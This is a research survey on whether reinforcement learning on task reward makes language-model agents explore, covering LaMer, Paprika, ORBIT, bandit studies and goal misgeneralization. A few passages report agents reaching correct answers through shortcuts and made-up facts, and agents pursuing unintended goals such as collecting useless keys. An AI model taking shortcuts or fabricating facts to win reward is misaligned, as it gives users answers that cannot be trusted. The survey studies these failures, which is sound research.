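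### Exploration in the middle of a task

Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, measured exploration while agents worked on ALFWorld tasks, which avoids the problem of agents having no goal. They trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one on task reward alone and the other with an added penalty of 1/40 of the success reward each time an observation repeated within an attempt.

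This penalty is an intrinsic bonus in another form. If an attempt has $L$ observations and $D$ of them are repeats, the agent sees $L-D$ different observations, and its total penalty is

$$-\gamma D = \gamma\,(L-D) - \gamma L$$

where $\gamma$ is the size of each penalty. That equals a bonus of $\gamma$ for every new observation, minus a charge of $\gamma$ for every observation received. Among attempts of the same length, the agent loses least by seeing as many different things as possible, whether or not they help with the task.

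After 100 training steps, the researchers tested both agents on 128 tasks in rooms that had appeared in training and 128 in new rooms. In the new rooms, they found:

| | Task reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Observations that were repeats | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Searching actions that revealed something new | 40.4% | 67.1% |
| Different locations visited | 4.87 | 6.88 |
| Attempts in which the agent found the target object | 64.8% | 85.9% |

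The agent trained on task reward alone did search, and it found the object in most attempts. But after 100 training steps, it still often went back to places it had already checked. Avoiding these repeat visits would normally earn more task reward, so the penalty taught a useful behavior that training on task reward alone had not.

GiGPO, a different training method that gives more precise credit to individual actions, did better with task reward alone. Dupty and colleagues trained an agent with it for longer, and that agent succeeded on 82.8% of tasks in new rooms. Their own agent, trained for 300 steps with the penalty, succeeded on 94.5%. They note that larger models may fail less often in these ways. Each comparison used a single trained agent per method, so chance differences between training runs could account for part of the gap.

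### Learning to experiment by imitation

A language model might explore because it has learned to imitate people who do. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, showed that an agent can learn to run experiments by predicting an expert's recorded actions, with no reward in training. Their task resembled that of Dasgupta and colleagues, with a new system of five linked variables in each attempt. The expert first set each variable in turn to see its effect, then used what it had learned to make a chosen variable as large as possible.

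The researchers designed the test so that copying particular answers from training would not work. In the training records, variable D never influenced variable E. In the test, D was the strongest influence on E or part of the strongest chain of influence. The agent ran its own experiments, discovered the new link and came close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's much more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value.

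In this version, the exploration could have been a fixed routine. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added a task with ten variables and a cue showing which five mattered at any time. The agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, even for combinations that never appeared in training. The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only to predict the next word. It could apply the strategy to new cases when given a few examples of experiments with explanations and reasoning.

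Any language model's exploration could therefore come from imitation, so a finished model's behaviour alone can't show that task reward produced it. Comparing the same model before and after training, as Schmied and colleagues did, is more informative, but the reward may only strengthen a habit the model had already learned from text. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, the exploratory steps didn't reduce the agent's reward, so the agent didn't have to learn from imitation when information is worth giving up reward for.

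### What still limits exploration

Language models read meaning into the names of their options. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested this in *Semantic Bandits* with three arms that had average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In the simplest version, the rewards had no noise, so pulling each arm once revealed which was best. They varied only the labels and measured regret on a scale where 0 means always choosing the best arm and 1 means always choosing the worst. The UCB algorithm scored 0.15.

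With random strings as labels, Qwen3-32B scored 0.16. When the labels "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest" matched the rewards, it scored 0.00 because it went straight to the best arm. With "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped, it scored 0.79. In a clothing-recommendation version with swapped labels, OLMo-3.1-32B scored 1.00, choosing the worst option every time. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did much better and usually stayed close to UCB. Its worst score was 0.56, in the clothing version with labels it could rank using general knowledge.

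Labels such as "Highest" are usually accurate, so an agent with a strong enough prior would be right to trust them without testing the alternatives. But in these games, testing each arm would have taken very little effort and shown whether the label was right. The models also explored much more after negative rewards than after positive ones. They seem to have treated any positive reward as good enough without knowing what the other arms would give. Warning the models about misleading labels raised exploration only slightly, and adding an instruction to explore raised it much more. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, so the exact scores are uncertain.

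Models also settle too early when their options are other models. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, had an agent assign 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to one of two helpers. One helper answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. The prompt included each helper's record and a note that a helper with few attempts might deserve another try. Over 30 runs, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to give nearly all the questions to one helper, often the worse one.

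This version of the test is hard because even an agent that split the questions evenly between the helpers would end up favouring the worse one roughly a quarter of the time. Mistakes also have little effect, since always using the worse helper loses only five correct answers on average. The prompt didn't say how many questions remained, which an agent needs to know to judge how much it would gain from trying a helper. The failures were harder to excuse when the gap between the helpers was larger. Qwen2.5-7B often stayed with a helper that was right only 10% of the time when the other was right 50% of the time. GPT-5 spread its choices somewhat more than the other two models but still often settled on one helper too soon.

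Choi and colleagues then looked for the cause in Qwen2.5-7B, using helpers that were right 60% and 40% of the time. In 50% of runs with the ordinary prompt, the model was mostly using the worse helper by the end. Giving it the UCB formula reduced this to 23.3%, and giving it UCB scores computed by a calculator reduced it to zero. Qwen could act on the right information but did not reliably produce it, as was also true of the Gemma model that played well after trying every arm. Unlike that larger Gemma model, Qwen followed the UCB scores once it had them.

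The newest models in these studies are Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and AI companies have since released stronger ones. Greater capability seems to help, but GPT-5 still explored too little. When Choi and colleagues put it in a team with three much smaller models to answer difficult science questions, it consulted the same model in 294 of 297 interactions. In another team, ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B each held different documents, and which copy had the relevant one varied by question. These agents did worse when they chose whom to consult than when they consulted each other at random. An algorithm that gave extra weight to uncertain choices did better than both, although it also learned which kinds of answer were worth consulting.

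## Can training over repeated attempts make language-model agents explore?

Training over repeated attempts makes language-model agents much more likely to succeed within a few tries, but only part of that improvement clearly comes from exploring. Ordinary task training scores each attempt separately, so it doesn't reward an agent for using one attempt to learn something that would help in the next. Meta-reinforcement learning solved this problem for small networks by crediting early actions with reward from later attempts. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to language models with a method called LaMer.

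### How LaMer links attempts

A LaMer block has up to three attempts at the same task, all from the same starting state. The block ends if the agent succeeds. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on its mistakes and a better plan. The reflection and a record of the failed attempt then go into the model's context for the next attempt. The weights stay fixed within a block.

In training, LaMer credits an action in the first attempt with the return

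$$G = g_1 + \gamma_{\text{traj}}\,g_2 + \gamma_{\text{traj}}^2\,g_3$$

Here $g_1$ is the task reward still to come in the first attempt, and $g_2$ and $g_3$ are the rewards from the second and third. Success gives a reward of 10 and failure gives 0. An action in the second attempt gets credit for reward in the rest of that attempt and, at a discount, for reward in the third. Later rewards within each attempt are also discounted. The reflections receive credit from later attempts, so the model also learns to write more useful ones.

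The cross-attempt discount, $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$, sets how much later attempts count. At the usual value of 0.6, and ignoring discounting within attempts, success is worth 10 on the first attempt, 6 on the second and 3.6 on the third. Jiang and colleagues got their best results with 0.6 on two of their tasks and 0.9 on a third, so a higher value isn't always better.

### Success within three attempts

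Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on three tasks. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets. In MineSweeper, it works out where the mines are from numbers revealed as it opens squares. In Webshop, it looks for a product that matches a description. GiGPO was the strongest method that trained on single attempts. For each update, GiGPO used 24 separate attempts at a task, while LaMer used eight blocks of up to three attempts. The two methods therefore had about the same amount of data, but LaMer took roughly twice as long to train.

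The table shows success rates in per cent. "With memory" means that the agent could see its earlier attempts and reflections during the test.

| | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, first attempt | 41.6 | 52.0 | 73.4 |
| LaMer, first attempt | 42.4 | 44.1 | 67.8 |
| GiGPO, within three attempts | 44.1 | 55.1 | 75.2 |
| GiGPO with memory, within three | 47.9 | 60.4 | 74.0 |
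| LaMer, within three attempts | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

On MineSweeper, LaMer succeeded less often than GiGPO on the first attempt but much more often within three attempts. LaMer's training objective favours this pattern. With the values above, the LaMer agent's success rates score about 6.0 per block under that objective, and those of GiGPO without memory score about 5.4. GiGPO would score higher only if $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ were below about 0.36.

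We would expect an agent that gives up early reward for information to do worse on its first attempt, but LaMer didn't always do worse. On Sokoban, it was slightly ahead on the first attempt. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the MineSweeper experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, LaMer also led on the first attempt, by 47.7% to 39.1%. The Sokoban improvement must come from planning better after a mistake or from trying a different solution, because the agent can see the whole board and the prompt explains the rules, which leaves no hidden facts to uncover.

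LaMer also did better than ordinary training on unfamiliar chores in ALFWorld, the text-based household world. After training on four types of chore, it succeeded on 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training, and on 50.2% of tasks that involved placing two objects, compared with 36.0%. The unfamiliar chores took place in the same kind of household as the training chores. LaMer's lead was about as large on cleaning, one of the chores it had trained on.

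### Does LaMer induce exploration?

The main comparison was somewhat unfair to GiGPO, because its agent had no memory of earlier attempts. Adding this memory closed about a third of LaMer's lead on Sokoban and a quarter on MineSweeper, but slightly lowered GiGPO's score on Webshop. Because the GiGPO agent had not been trained to use the memory, this test doesn't show how much of the remaining lead comes from assigning credit across attempts and how much from training with the memory.

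Performance depended heavily on what the agents kept in memory. LaMer agents that kept only their reflections did better than those that kept both reflections and full records, scoring 80.5% against 74.4% on MineSweeper. Agents that kept only the records scored 34.8% on Sokoban, worse than GiGPO without any memory. On that task, then, the agent needed both a link between attempts and the designers' instruction to stop, find its mistakes and plan again.

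As evidence that LaMer "induces" exploration, Jiang and colleagues measured how varied the agents' behaviour was. They ran each agent several times on the same task and calculated the entropy of its action sequences, which is highest when the runs are spread evenly over many different sequences. The untrained model's behaviour was the most varied. LaMer reduced this variety less than GiGPO did, so on this measure it kept more of the existing variety but added none. The untrained model's variety was of little use, since it solved only 8.6% of MineSweeper boards within three attempts.

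Varied play also makes the rate of success within three attempts hard to interpret. If all boards were equally difficult, an agent that solved 44.1% of them on any one attempt and remembered nothing would solve 82.5% within three. The figure would be lower on real boards, which differ in difficulty, but an agent that varies its play would still gain more from extra attempts than one that repeats itself. A clearer test would be to erase the LaMer agent's memory between attempts and measure how much of the improvement remains.

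In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained LaMer and GiGPO themselves, and their results cast further doubt on LaMer's advantage. GiGPO did better on Sokoban (71.9% to 68.8%) and Webshop (79.7% to 70.3%), and LaMer was only slightly ahead on ALFWorld. Unlike Jiang and colleagues, they let the model reason at length before acting, so LaMer's advantage may depend on the set-up.

Their own method, MAGE, rewards each attempt for its improvement on the one before. Without discounting, the improvements over three attempts add up to

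$$R_1 + (R_2 - R_1) + (R_3 - R_2) = R_3$$

where $R_n$ is the reward of attempt $n$, so only the last attempt counts and early failures cost nothing. In practice, Yang and colleagues also used a discount of 0.6, which gives the early attempts some weight. MAGE reached 77.3% on Sokoban and 100% on Webshop. A version without credit across attempts still improved from one attempt to the next but ended lower.

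### Exploring better or using information better?

In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) removed the reflection prompts. Their method, ORBIT, trains a model on five games, including Hangman and blackjack, with three attempts per block. The reward is the number of attempts that succeed, with no exploration bonus or entropy term. They tested an 8-billion-parameter model on two games it had not trained on. One was a maze that it had to get through while seeing only the squares around it. The other was Mastermind, where it had three guesses per attempt to find a hidden sequence.

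The last two columns count the new states that the agent visited after failing.

| Training | Maze, third attempt | Mastermind, third attempt | New states after one failure | New states after two failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 27% | 1.64 | 0.94 |
| Single attempts | 45% | 21% | 4.11 | 1.27 |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% | 4.69 | 1.48 |

These success rates count only the third attempt, so they are better evidence of learning within a block than the rate of succeeding at least once in three tries. The ORBIT model's success rate rose with each attempt in both games, while the rate for the model trained on single attempts levelled off or fell. In one maze, the ORBIT model wrote, without being asked to reflect, that going up from one square had failed before and that it would go right this time.

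However, most of the increase in new states had already appeared with single-attempt training. Such training caused narrowing in other experiments, but it may not have done so here because all five training games involve hidden information. ORBIT increased the number of new states relatively little but greatly improved success on Mastermind, so it may mainly have taught the model to use what it had learned.

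Lin and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter version, which matched GPT-5.2 on the two games. Larger models gained most on the third attempt, and the largest sometimes did worse on the first. Lin and colleagues suggest that the largest model was using the first attempt to gather information. But for this comparison they picked the version of each model that did best on the third attempt, which could favour versions that did worse on the first.

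*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) separated exploring from using information by switching agents partway through a series of ten different tasks that shared a hidden pattern. In number guessing, for example, the agent had to find a number between 1 and 1,000, but the answers always came from the same two or three numbers. One agent played the first few tasks, then another took over with the full record of those tasks. If replacing the first agent raises the second one's score, the replacement gathered better information. A higher score after replacing only the second agent means that the new agent used the same information better.

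Mittal and colleagues trained one Qwen3-8B agent on linked tasks and another on single tasks, then varied which agent played before and after a switch point. With the switch at the fourth task, having the linked-task agent play first raised the score after the switch by 2.5% or 14.2%, depending on which agent finished. Having it play second raised that score by 16.4% or 29.5%, depending on which agent started. Across all switch points, the gain was 0.7% to 17.4% from exploring (playing first) and 13% to 30% from using information (playing second).

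But number guessing gives an agent little room to improve its exploration, because it learns the pattern by finding the numbers, which the task already rewards. In the other games, linked training improved both abilities, and which one improved more depended on the game.

Models without this training can also fail to use information they already have. In another number game, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that the nine previous answers had all been between 1461 and 2278, then guessed 5365, the midpoint of the range it had been given.

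### Paprika: learning to ask questions

Training on single attempts can also teach an agent to gather information, if each attempt requires it. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built ten groups of text games for this purpose, including twenty questions, Battleship, a murder mystery and a customer-service problem. In all of them, the agent lacks information it needs and has a limited number of turns to find it.

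Their method, Paprika, trains Llama 3.1 8B on its own games. The model plays each task 20 times, or 100 times for Mastermind, with settings that make its choices varied. Paprika then pairs the best game, a success in the fewest turns, with a randomly chosen game that failed or took much longer. Training first imitates the successful games and then teaches the model to prefer the better of each pair. The second stage adds a preference term, which training increases:

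$$\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(a_t^w\mid h_t^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^w\mid h_t^w)}-\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(a_t^l\mid h_t^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l\mid h_t^l)}\right)$$

Here $a_t$ is the model's action at turn $t$ after history $h_t$, and $w$ and $l$ mark the better and worse games. $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed earlier copy. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The term grows as the model becomes more likely to act as it did in the better game and less likely to act as it did in the worse one. A good early question therefore gets credit for the success that followed, even though the question itself earned no reward, but a lucky guess gets the same credit.

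Training on about 22,500 games with Paprika raised the model's average success rate across the ten groups by 47% of its original value and reduced the number of turns it needed. To test transfer, Tajwar and colleagues trained on nine groups and tested on the tenth. Success on bandits rose from 42.25% to 62.25% without any training on them. The improvement on Mastermind was minimal.

The bandit result shows that a model can apply a way of gathering information that it learned in quite different games. The agent had 20 pulls and then had to name the best arm. Only that answer counted, so pulling a worse arm didn't reduce its reward, and the result doesn't show that the model would give up reward for information.

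### Is the choice of tasks a hidden bonus?

Tajwar and colleagues deliberately chose games that an agent can't win without gathering information. One could object that this choice is another way of building in curiosity. A designer can teach an agent to ask questions by rewarding each question, or by rewarding only wins in games that require questions.

The objection is correct that the designer's choice of training tasks matters. The tasks act as an agent's prior beliefs, and as the two-armed bandit showed, changing those beliefs can change whether the agent ever tests an arm, even when the reward stays the same. So results like Paprika's don't show that training on just any set of tasks would teach an agent to ask questions.

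Choosing tasks that require exploration differs from adding an exploration bonus, because the agent gets no reward for a question whose answer doesn't help it complete the task. Paprika's training discourages such questions by favoring the games that the model won in the fewest turns. The designers also didn't specify which questions to ask. Useful questions differ between games such as murder mysteries and Battleship, and the model had to find them itself.

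Every game in Paprika's training required information, so the model could have learned either to ask when the answer would help or simply to ask first. These two policies lead to the same behavior in all ten groups. They would differ in a game of twenty questions where the opening message already gave the answer. Adding such games to the training could also teach the agent when not to ask.

Tajwar and colleagues use "curious" in a limited sense, meaning that the agent gathers only the information it needs for the task. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, would reserve the word for systems that predict how their environment will respond, choose actions to improve those predictions and keep what they learn beyond the context window. Paprika and LaMer keep what they learn about a new task only in context, so they don't meet the last condition. Amayuelas and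 colleagues accept that a network could meet some of the other conditions internally, in ways researchers can't easily see. In such cases, they would say only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity.

### Search agents rewarded for the final answer

Task reward can naturally lead agents to look things up, because they often can't answer a question correctly otherwise. But rewarding correct answers doesn't reliably reward good searching. In *MultiAgent-OPD*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a team in which a leader assigns subtasks to searchers and an answerer writes the final answer. They point out that a searcher can earn nothing for a helpful report if another member of the team doesn't use it. Smaller agents had a similar problem when they couldn't yet use what they found.

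Sun and colleagues therefore gave the searchers a different training signal, and the result can't count as exploration emerging from task reward alone. A tenth of the leader's reward depends on how many steps include a search, up to six. The searchers learn from a teacher model that received a small reward for searching, given in full if it searched at least twice. Both rewards are intrinsic bonuses because they reward searching whether or not the results help.

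Many methods that use final-answer rewards judge an attempt by comparing it with other attempts at the same question. *ARBOR* (2026) points out that if all the attempts succeed or all fail, the agent learns nothing from the comparison. On a question that the agent always gets wrong, a careful search that nearly found the answer gets no more credit than no search at all. According to *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), agents trained with final-answer rewards can also reach correct answers through shortcuts and made-up facts, and the reward doesn't distinguish these answers from ones based on evidence.

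Training over linked attempts seems to help. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, had an agent answer each question three times using a search tool, with a reflection after each answer. In training, every correct answer earned a reward. In testing, the agent wasn't told whether its answers were right, so it had to judge for itself whether to keep looking. Across seven sets of questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 46.0%, compared with 42.1% for Search-R1, a model trained on single attempts. The model trained on linked attempts also searched more often, though answering three times gave it more chances to search.

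An agent can search more without searching better. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) compared what research agents chose to investigate before and after they were trained to make such choices. A judge that didn't see the final results found that the trained agents more often targeted unresolved questions. This is a closer measure of exploration than the number of searches, but it depends on how the judge interpreted the agents' reasoning.

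Xiao and colleagues also tested removing credit across attempts while keeping the three attempts and the reflections. The average score fell from 46.0% to 43.8%, only slightly above the 43.5% that Search-R1 scored in the same comparison. In another version, they gave no reward for the early attempts, so the agent could use them purely to gather information. This lowered scores on all seven sets of questions but raised the score from 41.3% to 43.2% on an eighth, harder set that required longer searches.

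## Do agents come to value information for its own sake?

No experiment has yet shown that an agent trained only on task reward comes to value information for its own sake. Hardly any experiment so far could have shown this, because agents can seek information for very different reasons and still behave the same way.

Suppose the robot chef opens all the cupboards whenever it enters a new kitchen. It may have worked out that it needs cinnamon and that one of the cupboards probably contains some, in which case it values the information *instrumentally*, as a means to cooking the meal. It may instead do this out of habit. Opening cupboards helped in nearly every kitchen it trained in, so it now opens them whether or not the contents matter. Or knowing what is in the cupboards may have become a *final goal*, something it pursues even when it helps with nothing else. In an ordinary kitchen, all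 three robots would open the cupboards and then cook.

### Tests that would tell them apart

An experimenter has to separate looking from its usual payoff. The two-armed bandit with ten pulls shows how. Arm A is the sure 0.6, arm B is the gamble that pays either 1 or nothing, and arm C, whichever kind it is, is never worth pulling. The experimenter can change the game in four ways:

- *Useless information:* the agent can pay 0.01 to learn which kind of arm C is.
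- *Last attempt:* the agent has one pull left, so testing B loses 0.2 on average and the result comes too late to use.
- *Answer supplied:* the agent learns before its first pull that B is the bad kind.
- *Harmful discovery:* the first pull of B costs an extra 2, so testing B lowers expected reward by 0.76 over ten pulls.

| Test | Works out what information is worth | Has a habit of testing B | Wants to know |
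|---|---|---|---|
| Useless information | Declines | Pays only if the offer resembles something it did in training | Pays, if knowing is worth more than 0.01 to it |
| Last attempt | Pulls A | Pulls B | Pulls B, if knowing is worth more than 0.2 to it |
| Answer supplied | Pulls A | Pulls B | Pulls A, because it already knows |
| Harmful discovery | Avoids B | Pulls B | Pulls B, if knowing is worth more than 0.76 to it |

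An agent that pulls B out of habit often makes the same choice as one that strongly values knowing what B is for its own sake. Telling the agent what B is distinguishes the two, because an agent that wants to know has nothing left to find out about B. Adding a button that reveals what B is would also distinguish them. An agent that wants to know should press it even with no pulls left, while an agent with a habit of pulling B would have no reason to.

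The useless-information test works only if the agent understands that the information is useless. Knowing what B is can be worth up to 1.6 over ten pulls, so an agent that believed there was even a 1% chance of the offered information being equally useful would be right to give up 0.01 for it. It may well have learned to believe this if every clue in training was helpful.

There is also no sharp line between following a good habit and calculating what to do. A network trained on blocks of every length could learn the right first pull for each length without calculating anything, and it would pass the last-attempt test. The difference would appear only in conditions unlike those in training.

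### What the nearest experiments found

Nobody seems to have tested whether a trained agent will accept a penalty to see information it knows is useless. Several studies from 2025 and 2026, all using language models, come fairly close to one of the four tests.

Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, varied the price of useful information. Their agent, Qwen3-8B, had to answer a question from a data file without knowing the file's format. The format had three hidden features, such as the character that separates the columns. The agent could run a test that revealed one feature, or guess the format and run its code. A correct answer earned

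$$R = d_u^{\,U}\, d_c^{\,C}$$

where $U$ is the number of tests, $C$ is the number of times the agent ran code, and $d_u$ and $d_c$ are numbers up to 1 that set the price of each. In some tasks a test cost more than running the code, and in others it cost much less.

After reinforcement learning on this reward, the agent ran fewer tests on average (2.13, down from 2.67), but it always ran one before its first attempt at the code, whatever the prices. This looks like a habit, and training did not create it, because the untrained model also tested first. When Ding and colleagues gave the untrained model an estimate of how likely each format was, it began to adjust its choices to the prices.

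In a simpler game, one of three boxes held a prize, and each check of a box shrank the prize. Qwen3-8B followed the optimal policy in 94% of games when it had the odds and could reason before acting, but in only 20% when it had the odds and could not reason first. The same model can therefore gather information out of habit in one setting and work out the value of gathering it in another.

Models with search tools can gather information that is closer to useless. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave models a mixture of answerable questions and questions with no answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Access to search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it reduced how often the models correctly declined to answer the unanswerable ones, from 54.7% to 47.7%. When OpenAI's o4-mini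 could search up to 19 times, its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches, while costs kept rising and it declined to answer unanswerable questions less and less often.

The models kept searching when it could not help, and this made their answers worse. But they had no reason to be sure in advance that a search would fail, and the test did not penalize searching. Xie and colleagues suspect that training on final outcomes encourages long, inefficient reasoning. A model that has never been penalized for searching will tend to search too much, even if it uses information only to improve its answer.

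The Horizon Task, a psychology experiment in which people have either one choice or six, is a suitable design for the last-attempt test. *CogBench* (2024) applies it to language models. The player first sees four results that the experimenter has arranged, sometimes three from one option and one from the other. To pass, the player must favour the less familiar option less with one choice than with six. People generally pass. According to *Exploring the Sensitivity of LLMs' Decision-Making Capabilities* (2023), they mostly exploit with one choice and shift gradually from exploring to exploiting with six. The task would suit agents trained like RL² very well, since their designers know exactly what reward they received.

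DeepMind's AdA scored about the same on its first attempt whether or not it would get more attempts. This could be because it experimented out of fixed habit, or because experimenting didn't conflict with earning reward. It did better on a test similar to the answer-supplied one, usually no longer experimenting on simple tasks after an expert had shown it the solution.

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) placed complete solutions in language-model agents' working environments, usually as a file with an obvious name. On command-line tasks, the agents came across the solution in about 80% of runs but opened or used it in only 37% to 50%. In 97.5% of runs on a set of everyday digital tasks, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b read a notice that a certain command would return the complete solution, but it used the command in only 0.5% of runs.

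An agent that had worked out that the file was useful would have opened it, and an agent that valued information for its own sake very probably would have too. Ignoring it looks more like following a routine. When gpt-oss-120b came across the solution in command-line runs, it used it 18% of the time at the lowest reasoning setting and 46% at the highest. Giving agents a special tool for editing files made them less likely to look, and Engländer and colleagues think this is because agents apply the tool without first examining their surroundings. Some agents may instead have taken the file for a way of cheating and left it alone, and the experiment would count that as a lack of curiosity.

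None of these studies made discovery harmful in a way that the agent could foresee. Together, they give some evidence that agents explore out of habit and that agents work out when information will be useful. None of the results has to be explained by agents valuing information for its own sake.

### Keys, chests and the wrong goal

The best-known example of a means that seems to have become an end involves keys. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key, while picking up a key earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. They then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

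The agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detours delayed its reward. Occasionally it noticed the keys displayed in a corner of the screen to show what it was carrying, and spent the rest of the attempt trying to reach them.

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. In new conditions, the agent still acts competently but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its reward defined. This can happen when two goals lead to much the same behaviour throughout training, because the reward then barely distinguishes between them. The researchers suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because it happens more often than opening chests.

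The same thing could happen with information as with the keys. In most tasks used to teach exploration, information is scarce and nearly all of it is useful. An agent could learn to gather any information it can reach, and the mistake would show up only in an environment full of useless information.

However, the experiment can't show whether the agent wanted keys or merely had a habit of heading for them. Both would look the same, and the definition of goal misgeneralization depends only on how the agent appears to act. Looking inside the network wouldn't easily settle the question either. In another of the researchers' games, the agent had learned to run to the right-hand end of a level, where the coin always was in training. The part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just in front of the end wall. Yet when the researchers made the wall passable, the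 agent ran through it and kept going all 114 times it got there, so its behaviour suggested a different goal from the estimates.

Amayuelas and colleagues' definition of curiosity excludes systems that choose their actions entirely by task reward, however thoroughly they explore. An agent could therefore pass every behavioural test for wanting to know without settling whether it values information for its own sake.

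### When a limited agent needs a different reward

Keys became a goal by accident. There is a stronger argument that a means sometimes *ought* to become an end. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished between what a designer wants an agent to achieve and the internal reward from which the agent learns. They define the best internal reward for an agent $A$ as

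$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\bigl[F(h)\bigr]$$

Here $E$ is an environment drawn at random, $h$ is everything that happens to the agent while it learns in $E$ from the internal reward $r$, and $F(h)$ is that history's score on the designer's measure, called fitness. The definition does not require $r$ to resemble $F$.

In one experiment, a simulated bird searched for worms in three corridors. Fitness was the number of worms it ate in 10,000 steps. After each worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the bird could see it only on arrival. The researchers searched for the best mixture of two internal rewards, one for eating and the other for doing something it hadn't done recently. For action $a$ in state $s$, the second was

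$$1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a)}$$

where $c(s,a)$ is the number of steps since the bird last took that action there.

| Internal reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best mixture found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

With the best mixture of rewards, the bird earned 0.89 for taking an action it hadn't taken for ten steps, about six times the reward for eating a worm. A bird rewarded mostly for novelty ate far more than one rewarded only for eating.

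The bird needed the bonus because it planned as though only its current position mattered, so it couldn't take into account that it had just searched a corridor. It expected food wherever it had found food before, and when it was rewarded only for eating, it got stuck. A bird with a working memory and a better model of the world would not have needed the bonus.

In a second experiment, the benefit came much later. An agent lived for 20,000 steps in a room with two boxes that contained food only in the second half of its life. The best internal reward favoured opening boxes over other activities while the agent was hungry. The agent therefore opened the boxes while they were empty, and already knew how to reach them when food appeared. Other rewards made it open boxes even more often, but then it neglected to eat.

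All this exploration was rewarding in itself for the agent, though for the designer it was a means to an end. The researchers, not the agents, made it rewarding in itself. They chose novelty and the state of the boxes as possible components of the reward, and their search set the weight of each.

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) removed much of this help. They let a recurrent network compute the internal reward from everything that had happened in the agent's life, and trained it to maximise the task reward the agent earned over that life. Each life began with an untrained agent that learned only from the internal reward. The researchers did not tell the network to reward novelty.

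In one set of tasks, the agent had 200 attempts to find and return to a hidden goal, which stayed in the same place throughout the agent's life. The reward network learned to reward the agent for visiting new places until it found the goal, and then for going back there. Two standard hand-designed bonuses, one for rarely visited places and one for surprise, kept the agent exploring after there was nothing useful left to find.

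Another set of tasks contained three objects. In each life, A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The agent could not know the exact values in advance, but B could never be better than C. The network encouraged the agent to try A and C, then return to the better one, and it discouraged visits to B from the start. It thus rewarded the agent for gathering information only when that information might change its choice. This resembles the useless-information test, but trying B also lost reward, which is enough to explain why the network discouraged it.

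These learned rewards are the clearest demonstration that task reward can create a reward for exploring, and they show how closely such a reward can track the usefulness of the information. But they depend on a design in which one network rewards another. Zheng and colleagues also trained an RL² agent, which has no separate internal reward, on the same kind of task, and it did better. Agents like RL² and AdA can learn a good exploration policy directly, so their training doesn't have to produce a liking for novelty.

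### Animals and useless news

Evolution resembles the outer loop of training, with reproduction as its selection criterion, yet many animals seek information that has no obvious connection to reproduction. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) let two thirsty macaques choose between two coloured targets by looking at one of them. A few seconds later, the monkey received a large or a small drink of water, with equal probability whichever target it had chosen. Before the drink arrived, one colour produced a symbol that revealed the size of the drink, while the other produced a symbol that meant nothing.

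Within days, one monkey was choosing the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other almost always. The information could not get them any more water. It might have helped them prepare to drink, for instance by tensing their cheeks, so the researchers ran a second version in which the monkeys always learned the size of the drink before it came and chose only whether to learn it sooner. Both monkeys still preferred to know at once. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched their choice, so they were not just attached to a colour. Brain cells that responded to the prospect of water also responded to the prospect of information.

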